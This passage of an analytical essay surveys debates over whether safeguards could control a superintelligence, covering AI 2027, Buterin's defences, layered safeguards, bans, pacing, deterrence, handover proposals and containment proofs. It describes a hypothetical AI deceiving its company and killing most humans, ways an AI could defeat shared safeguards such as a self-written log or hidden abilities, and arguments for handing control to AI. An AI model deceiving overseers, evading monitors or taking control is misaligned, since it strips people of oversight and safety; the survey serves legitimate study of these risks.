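The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main obstacle is how slowly societies take up new technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes three stages: inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. In the world they describe, people and organisations keep control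 of advanced AI, and more and more human work consists of controlling it.

They called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and rejected scenarios in which AI improves explosively, so they mainly dispute premise 1. They don't claim that safeguards would beat a superintelligence. They described what they saw as the median outcome and said they didn't know what would come after it.

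Kapoor and Narayanan have since paid more attention to rapid progress. With Rishi Bommasani, they set out a research programme for a new non-profit in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They want a broad range of defences centred on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, with alignment as only one part. This is partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think people can rely on keeping them out of the wrong hands.

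Bottlenecks are hard to rely on because many of them only slow down people who follow the rules. A clinical trial delays a drug company because the company can't legally sell the drug without one, but an AI planning to harm people wouldn't apply for approval. Other bottlenecks apply to everyone, such as the time it takes to build a factory. Competition also encourages people to remove bottlenecks, as Aguirre argued. Removing some bottlenecks is desirable, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to find out whether drug testing could be faster.

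They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does at tasks whose success is easy to verify and at open-ended ones. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If this gap lasts, it may protect some safeguards more than others. An AI can practise breaking into computers because it can easily check whether it got in. Practising a five-year campaign to win a government's trust would be much harder, because there is no quick way to score the attempt.

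These views are far from those of people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that it is hard to find a middle ground between their position and that of AI 2027, the scenario Buterin criticised.

### AI 2027 and the defenders' own AI

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, their best guess about what superhuman AI might do over the next five years. An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, races an imaginary Chinese one, DeepCent, to build ever more capable AIs. In one ending, the United States slows down at a critical moment so that people can follow its AI's reasoning, and humanity survives. In the other, the race continues. OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved alignment, and its AI, Agent-5, wins the trust of the company and the US government.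 An AI called Consensus-1 eventually controls the world and covers much of it with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides people are in the way, kills most of them with secretly released biological weapons, and hunts down the survivors with drones. Kokotajlo has since said that the authors didn't expect things to go quite that fast, and that he regrets not putting a later year in the title.

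In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objected that the scenario gives one side enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly change. People in it cure cancer and ageing by 2029, so he asked why they wouldn't also get much better at protecting themselves. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

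His example for disease shows how modest measures can add up. He suggested that cleaner air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, quick testing and quarantine threefold, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together these give

$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18.$$

An outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, a common estimate of that number is 12 to 18 in a population with no immunity. An eighteenfold reduction would therefore bring it to one or less. Without the stronger immune response, the reduction would be only twelvefold, and a disease that started at 15 would still spread, at 1.25 new infections per case. An engineered disease could be harder to contain than measles. Buterin also expects networks of sensors to recognise new viruses in the environment, which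 would make it hard for one to spread worldwide unnoticed.

He aimed to make the outcome of such an attack uncertain enough that a powerful AI wouldn't risk it, though he didn't claim that people would come through unharmed. Suppose an AI values its present position at 80 percent of the value of a complete takeover, and would lose everything if it tried and failed. An attack is then worthwhile only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of success, so even mediocre defences might deter it. But if the AI expects people to replace it next month, it might value its position at only 5 percent, and a 6 percent chance of success would be enough. Deterrence therefore depends on how much the AI has to lose as well as on the quality of the defences.

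Buterin was similarly hopeful about defending against hacking. If only the attacker had a superintelligent tool for finding bugs, he wrote, the attacker would find plenty of them. But if software developers had such tools too, they would find the bugs before releasing the program and leave none for the attacker. He expects some bugs to remain where it is hard to say exactly what people want a program to do, and in software that doesn't need to be secure, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

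Buterin admitted that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among experts. Cegłowski, who agrees with him that superintelligence wouldn't be all-powerful, was much gloomier about software. He said people can't even build a secure webcam, and code can contain crippling errors after years of use and heavy auditing. One of his examples was Ethereum, the platform Buterin co-founded, where somebody exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. Buterin's answer to such doubts is that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't produce secure code, superintelligence must be far weaker than AI 2027 assumes. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks secure code is impossible, but it doesn't help people who have to get the code from an AI they can't trust.

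The same difficulty arises with persuasion. Buterin wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have the help of an analyst only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. If this can't be arranged for everyone in time, he thinks it would help to provide such analysts to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions. Yudkowsky, commenting on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, doubted that defences would arrive early enough and asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by other AIs.

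### Whether a loyal AI would exist

Kokotajlo's main reply was that the defenders in AI 2027 have no loyal AI to help them. In the ending where everyone dies, nobody works out in time how to make a very capable AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain and DeepCent absorb, partner with or crush most of their competitors, so nearly all the AIs developing new technology share the aims of the AIs that people need protection from. By the time the company and the government trust a deceptive superintelligence, he wrote, the AIs are "the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards". This also responds to Hoel, who had given humanity nearly all the cards.

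Demski argued that if AIs design all the defensive technology, including Buterin's filters and sensors, and the best AIs are allied with one another, they can leave out whatever would stop them or build it badly. Having more companies build AIs might not help, because those AIs would have been trained on similar data with similar methods.

Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought that people could catch an AI doing this. OpenBrain's staff could ask both the AI and human experts for their 50 most promising defences. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about what the omission meant. He compared the staff to the public today, who can't easily tell whether an AI company is behaving reasonably or merely looking after its own interests. Lukas Finnveden objected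 that OpenBrain's staff would have far more influence over their AI than a few campaigners have over a company. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining that only a few junior employees did.

They also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo fears that even if a trustworthy AI existed, it would lose to a hostile one six months ahead of it. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Davidson thought a six-month delay would be fine, because it would take years to build the physical infrastructure an AI would need for a takeover. The disagreement is partly about how quickly factories and robots can multiply, which depends little on intelligence.

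Several powerful, hostile AIs might still not cooperate with each other. Davidson pointed out that one of them could inform on the rest in return for a reward, and that people can use courts and contracts to make their promises credible. An AI plotting to break the law can't offer its accomplices a contract that courts would enforce. Finnveden favours offering AIs rewards for informing but doesn't expect this to reliably prevent a takeover. He doubts that people would credibly offer enough, and thinks that beyond some level of AI ability, people could no longer tell which AI was telling the truth. The commenter Thane Ruthenis went further, arguing that a deal between ordinary humans and a superintelligence would be worthless because the humans could neither verify nor enforce it.

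Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less than this suggests. Buterin says his defences would work only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run physical security, Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences at once, and it doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival AI that prepared carefully enough could foil any particular method of attack, that more time would leave more room for defensive technology, and that building one dominant AI is not the only path. But he doubts that Buterin's conditions would hold.

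His reply is decisive within his scenario, where he and his co-authors assumed that no powerful AI would be loyal. In other scenarios, people would need at least one trustworthy AI not too far behind the most capable one, and they would need to know which AI it was. Identifying it may be harder than building it, because a company could build a loyal AI and still be unable to prove its loyalty to a government that another AI had already deceived.

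### Planning in a messy world

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that long-range planning is less useful in an unpredictable world than in chess. A chess player can see the whole board and knows what each move will do, whereas an AI trying to outmanoeuvre a government would have to cope with hidden information, accidents and people who change their minds. Hoel asked how an AI could conquer the world if it couldn't predict next week's weather. He thinks that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because predictions get worse and numbers and resources matter more.

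How much greater intelligence helps with a long plan depends on whether such plans fail mostly because of the planner's mistakes or because of bad luck. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all go as expected, and a good human planner gets each one right 90 percent of the time. The whole plan then works $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 percent, of the time. If luck causes most of the failures, even a perfect planner might reach only 92 percent per step and succeed about 19 percent of the time. If luck causes almost none of them and the perfect planner reaches 99 percent per step, its success rate rises to about 82 percent.

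An intelligent opponent would also change its plan in response to events rather than follow a fixed list of 20 steps. As one of Hoel's readers put it, you don't need to predict the weather if your plan works in any weather. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm through the winter without a forecast.

In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter argued that no agent can control more than it can predict. Another replied that a machine could influence many outcomes more subtly than people can, even if it couldn't predict everything. The first commenter's rule seems too strict, at least if it means predicting the disturbances themselves, because a thermostat can keep a room warm without predicting when it will get cold. But the thermostat only works because switching on the heating reliably warms the room, and an AI would similarly need to know how people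 were likely to respond to its actions.

But an AI needs repeated chances to fix its mistakes, and it may not get them if its failed attempts alert people. So the messiness of the world helps defenders most when they can see each of the AI's attempts and a failure sets the AI back. The messiness also causes problems for defenders' own long-range plans, such as a safeguard that has to work unchanged for 20 years.

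### Layers, and what they have in common

No single safeguard has to be very good if people use several. Suppose that there are five, each of which fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. All five fail together with probability

$$0.3^5 = 0.00243,$$

or 0.24 percent of the time. This is about one case in 400, from safeguards that nobody would trust on their own.

Now add a 20 percent chance of a common cause of failure that defeats all five. If $c$ is the probability of the common cause, $p$ the probability that a safeguard fails otherwise and $k$ the number of safeguards, the chance that they all fail is

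$$c + (1-c)\,p^k = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.00243 \approx 0.202.$$

The common cause raises the risk from 0.24 percent to about 20 percent. Adding five more safeguards of the same kind would reduce it only from 20.2 percent to 20.0, while halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it to about 10 percent.

Testing the safeguards separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Imagine a second set of five with the same 20 percent chance of a common cause, but where each safeguard otherwise fails only 12.5 percent of the time. Each one still fails 30 percent of the time overall, because

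$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 0.3.$$

Someone who tested these five safeguards one at a time would find the same failure rate as for the five independent ones, even though these are about 80 times as likely to all fail at once. To tell the two sets apart, testers would have to try all five safeguards together against an opponent able to exploit whatever they have in common, and no opponent with a superintelligence's abilities exists to test against.

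An opponent that anticipated all five safeguards could be this kind of common cause. Five burglars who each try one lock may fail separately, but one burglar who studies every lock and waits until they have a key to each can open them all. People can therefore accept the same arithmetic and still strongly disagree about how much layers help. Those who expect layers to work think the safeguards would mostly fail independently, while sceptics think one superior mind would defeat them together. But anticipating the safeguards is a common cause of failure only if it also gives the AI a way past each one.

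Safeguards are less likely to fail from a common cause if they work in different ways. If three people must each approve an AI's actions but all rely on a log that the AI itself writes, one false entry could deceive all three. A power switch that doesn't depend on the log would add more protection than a fourth person reading it. Demski's objection to Buterin is about a common cause of this sort, since filters, sensors and secure software are very different but might all come from the same group of AIs.

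Buterin prefers defences that make people harder to hurt over those that try to find and stop every attacker, which he calls armouring the sheep instead of hunting down the wolves. He worries that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. Kokotajlo agreed that armour is better where it is possible, but pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy. Air filters support Buterin's case better than body armour does, because a building's owner can install them once for everyone inside, and they keep working even if nobody has noticed an attack.

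## The case for acting before AI reaches that level

Defences such as air filters and loyal AI analysts would have to protect people from a powerful AI that already exists. Many people who expect these defences to fail think safeguards can still work earlier, by controlling whether, when and how anyone builds a superintelligence. Even MIRI holds that an aggressive enough policy response could avert catastrophe.

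That is consistent with its pessimism about controlling a superintelligence, because the policy would act on companies. Regulators can locate a company, question its employees and count its chips. Premise 1, that the AI is far more capable than the people checking it, isn't true yet, so even if the strong version of the prediction is right, it doesn't count against acting now. The proposals differ mainly in their assumptions about how long safety research will take and who will cooperate.

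### Banning it or putting it off

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises a bill that Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, introduced in September 2026. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries.

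A ban depends on people being able to tell when a system is about to cross the line. The bill draws the line in two places. The first covers an AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This threshold is much lower than superintelligence as most writers define it. It leaves a margin for error, but it would also forbid some systems that people might be able to control. The second covers an AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to the danger but harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether an AI could do it.

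The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If the strong version of the prediction is right, nobody could destroy one, so the ban would have to prevent it from being built.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Two months later, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing.

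The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, recommends a long delay. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The project presents this as a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under a verified agreement. They would disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work.

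This plan assumes the extra time would be enough to solve alignment. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes alignment as probably solvable with enough time. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the same interview, wrote that people would spend a cautious decade solving it, while spreading the technology's power widely and keeping everything reversible. Anyone who agrees with Yampolskiy that lasting control is impossible would expect the same outcome after that decade, though ten more years of life would still be worth having.

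The plan also works only if superintelligence remains expensive to build. One commenter on the scenario thought researchers would probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. The commenter wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers publish, as the United States has done with military radar. Others replied that the plan already includes measures to slow research on algorithms, and that about 90 percent of progress on algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power.

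If the American and Chinese governments both knew of a very efficient algorithm, either could run it in secret, so the agreement would be extremely hard to verify.

### How much time pacing would buy

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing AI development without stopping it. The signatories, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wanted the tools to be developed but didn't ask anyone to use them yet. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI explained why a company wouldn't slow down by itself: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

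Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely. He wrote that, with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small".

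His speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

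Delaying a training run may barely postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mostly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

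Waiting periods do better because they would apply to each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers would keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm the project's estimates.

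Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is about a third of that one-year minimum. If safety research needs three more years and dangerous AI is two years away, a 60-day waiting period would cut the shortfall from a year to about eight months.

However, the 2-to-3-day figure doesn't include the main benefit Anthropic wanted from the delay, which is six weeks to protect the next model before training begins. Anthropic gets that time even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. For preventing theft of the weights, those six weeks may matter more than when some capability appears.

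The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks pacing is the wrong response. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagined a car travelling at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop. He had originally compared Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

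The comparison is partly consistent with Amodei's view. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a driver who slows from 90 to 50 needs less than a third of the distance to stop, and might see the edge in time. Slowing to 85 shortens the distance by only about a tenth. But if the driver can't see the edge until the wheels are over it, slowing down isn't enough, and the driver has to stop before getting there.

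Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how many years people need. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States couldn't slow down for that long alone without losing its lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

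Amodei's optimism about careful work may be right for today's systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that safeguards solve most of their problems in practice, but objected that Amodei asserts without argument that the same will be true of much stronger AI. This gap is serious because Amodei rejects a pause partly because of that belief. He did write that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

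### Rivals who won't cooperate

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a form of restraint that doesn't require rivals to trust each other. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because retaliation would ruin them both. If one country is close to building a superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it loses control of the AI or keeps control and dominates everyone else. They therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try to build a superintelligence.

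Hendrycks and his co-authors think the AI superpowers are already in this position, and that voluntary pauses by companies can't end the race. To keep deterrence stable, they propose that governments build data centres far from cities, let rivals see enough of what happens inside them, and state clearly how they would escalate.

Deterrence needs less goodwill than a treaty, but it works only if rivals can find the project and damage it in time. Both are plausible for a data centre the size of a town, but much less so if someone can build superintelligence on modest hardware. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before the harm, based on a judgement about someone else's research. A government that judged wrongly might bomb an ordinary data centre.

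Another answer to rivals is for careful companies to build dangerous AI first. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, wants to keep open the option of these companies building it as far ahead of everyone else as possible, working to make it safe, and releasing it only when less careful companies are about to catch up. Buterin objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice a more polite nationalist arms race, since people on each side think they are the good ones and accelerate for that reason. The plan also depends on how long the lead is, because a company that is a few months ahead has only a few months to make an already dangerous AI safe.

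### Handing control to a trusted AI

Some people agree that humans can't keep lasting control of a superintelligence but don't rule out building one. They would hand control to an AI that people had good reason to trust. Forethought, a research organisation, published a case for aiming at "a kind of handoff". In one version, the AIs would roughly mirror human values. In the version the author prefers, the AIs would think hard about ethics and act on their conclusions, even if these differed greatly from current practice.

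Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that some Anthropic employees hold a view like this. Supporters argue that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters and cures diseases better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical to keep it from deciding. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say should replace human drivers once statistics show the cars are safer. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers can still reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

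Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quoted someone at a large AI company who said a handover to AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. He thought it much better than everyone dying.

Teslo objected that most of humanity hasn't consented to a handover and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards. She also asked how people could ever determine that an AI was benevolent. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, said that people "should not be okay" with a handover. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) objected even to rule by a benevolent superintelligence, so a perfect test of benevolence wouldn't satisfy him.

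Teslo's question about benevolence is the hardest for supporters of a handover to answer, because their plan depends on the AI being benevolent. Bostrom pointed out that a hostile AI would also behave well until it had control. The comparison with self-driving cars doesn't help much, because regulators can count crashes over millions of journeys and recall a bad model, whereas people would hand over the world once and might be unable to take it back. A handover therefore needs safeguards that work at least until the decision is made, so its supporters have as much reason as anyone to want more time.

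Opponents of a handover to AI have trouble describing an alternative. Barak wants people to use trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Being Against Handoverism* that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that would avoid a handover and be less bad than one.

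### Whether partial safety makes failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a philosophical argument in *AI Safety* that some attempts to act early could backfire. They ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. Anyone who knows this shouldn't give her the chalk.

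Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They count an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

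It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels. Cappelen and his co-authors presented their conclusion as highly implausible and invited readers to find the premise that fails. They considered three kinds of reply.

**Optimism** denies premise 1. Optimists think that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so a failure need not happen. If $h_i$ is the chance of a failure in year $i$, given that none has happened before, the chance of never having one is

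$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)\cdots$$

With a constant 5 percent risk of failure each year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.6 percent. But if the risk starts at 5 percent and halves every year, the chance of never having a failure is about 90 percent. So premise 1 depends on whether the yearly risk keeps falling or levels off.

Cappelen and his co-authors expect the risk to level off. Safety measures depend on fallible people, rules and switches, which limits how reliable they can become. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as smaller parts of a bullseye are harder to hit, while causing damage takes no such precision. Even if defences usually stayed ahead, a temporary lapse would be enough for disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will halve every year for ever, but they don't make failure certain, particularly if people stop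 making AI more powerful.

Supporters of **mitigation** deny premise 2. They accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and his co-authors answered that undoing damage is harder than causing it. They added that mitigation may make the timing of failures more varied, and that the extra harm from later failures would exceed the harm avoided through earlier ones.

That last point depends on how damage grows with power. Suppose damage equals the square of an AI's power. A certain failure at power 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes failure equally likely at power 5 and power 15, the average damage rises to

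$$\frac{25 + 225}{2} = 125.$$

But if 100 units of damage means everyone is dead and nothing can be worse, the failure at 15 also does 100, and the average falls to 62.5. The authors conceded that a ceiling on damage would limit their argument, but suggested that an AI might do worse than kill everyone. They also accepted that some measures help in both ways. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she does.

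**Holists** accept that safety makes the first failure worse, but they also consider everything that follows. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Other holists think that people would learn from failures, or that the benefits of AI would outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and his co-authors called it dangerous to bet on those benefits. They admitted that cases like the terrorist's are complicated, because destroying the village might lead people to protect the town.

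Holism seems to me to identify the real weakness, though the terrorist example isn't the best way to show it.

A climber who falls is back on the ground, but an AI failure that killed 10,000 people would leave the chips, the research and the rival companies in place, and the next system could be more powerful than the last. The authors replied that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. That is true only if each failure sends developers back to the start. Otherwise, withholding safety measures adds an early disaster without preventing the later one.

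So the argument fails against safety measures in general, but it is much stronger against those that mainly let developers build more powerful AI than they otherwise would. It gives no reason to oppose a ban or an enforced delay, because these limit how powerful AI becomes, and so premise 3 is false of them. Cappelen and his co-authors listed bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow.

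Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to classify. The company is using the time to meet the standard it set for training a stronger model, which makes the work look like chalk. But if Anthropic or a competitor would have trained an equally strong model anyway, the extra security is more like the handles.

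## What mathematics says about containing or predicting a superior intelligence

The arguments so far depend on judgements about what is likely, which a mathematical proof would not. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. This theorem is much weaker than the strong version of the prediction and does not prove it, although the paper's title and many press reports in early 2021 gave the impression that it did. Other results show that no intelligence could break certain ciphers or forecast certain events, but these limits refute only the most literal form of the strong version.

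### The halting problem

The proof starts from the question of whether a program will eventually stop, or halt. A program that counts to ten halts, while one that keeps adding one to a number without limit runs for ever. For more complicated programs it can be hard to tell, and running them may not settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can take any program and its input and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will halt.

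Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. A common modern version of his proof supposes that such a procedure exists, called Halt, and uses it inside another program, called Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary uses Halt to check whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it halts. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halt predicts. Halt is wrong in this case, so it can't be infallible.

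Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to harm. They described a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that takes in data $D$ about the state of the world and acts on the results. They then supposed that somebody had written a procedure, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that always reports correctly whether running $R$ on $D$ would harm people. Anyone who had it could solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$.
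2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and then runs a routine that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if $T$ halts, so it harms people if and only if $T$ halts.
4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. The answer also tells you whether $T$ halts.

HaltHarm is dangerous only if an arbitrary, harmless calculation halts, so predicting whether it is dangerous is exactly as hard as predicting whether the calculation halts. Nobody can write Harm, because it would have to make that prediction for every calculation, and the halting problem is unsolvable.

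This theorem is about programs in general, and applying it to superintelligence requires a further assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. They called such a machine containable only if people have a strategy that stops it whenever they have reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They concluded that nobody can contain it in that sense.

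In their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues wrote that "such containment" is impossible in principle. The published version more carefully said "total containment", and added that approximate methods could at best achieve "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". A safeguard that almost never fails is close to the opposite of what the claim that a superintelligence would defeat every safeguard predicts. But the paper didn't show how to achieve a small error rate for a superintelligence, and a small rate may be little comfort if one failure is fatal.

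### Checking one program instead of all of them

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied within weeks. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), they accepted the theorem but objected that engineers need to judge only the program they are about to run, not every possible program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can easily prove Pythagoras' theorem.

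One of the examples that Alfonseca and colleagues gave weakens their argument, because it shows that a problem no procedure can solve for every program can still be solved for a particular one. They used Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that rules out any general procedure for deciding whether programs behave in a given way, unless all of them do or none do. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it accepts exactly one input, which they called the password checker problem. But any competent programmer can write a program that compares the input with one stored password, and can be sure that it accepts nothing else.

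They also used Rice's theorem to argue that people might not know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. But a regulator enforcing a ban would be examining particular systems and could test each one. A superintelligence would be more likely to escape detection by hiding its abilities than because of Rice's theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues also used the example of busy beavers, and one case has been settled since they wrote. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes more symbols before halting than any other halting machine of its size. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021, the record holder with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that it was the busy beaver, because nobody had been able to analyze about 40 other machines. In 2024, an online collaboration resolved all of them and produced a computer-checked proof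 that the record stands. The general problem is still impossible, but people solved this case by working through particular machines with methods suited to each. Alfonseca and colleagues were still right that the methods must become more complicated, without limit, as the machines grow, and a superintelligence would be vastly larger than a five-state machine.

People could also settle for a checker whose only mistakes are rejecting harmless programs. It would approve a program only if it found a proof of safety within, say, an hour, and would reject everything else. If the proofs are sound and use the right definition of harm, it will never approve a harmful program. The halting problem doesn't rule this out, because the checker doesn't have to recognise every harmless program. Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the original paper, said in Process Online's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable*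 that people wouldn't know whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain the AI. A time limit solves that practical problem, as long as the AI stays off until the checker approves it.

A checker that rejects every program is safe but useless, so it matters whether any useful superintelligence could pass. Alfonseca and colleagues thought none could. Formal verification works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and they thought an AI that helped with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the whole state of the world. The CSER researchers answered that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, since none of the problems people want solved requires running them. They also pointed out that a person with pencil and paper can follow any program, yet nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable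 in principle.

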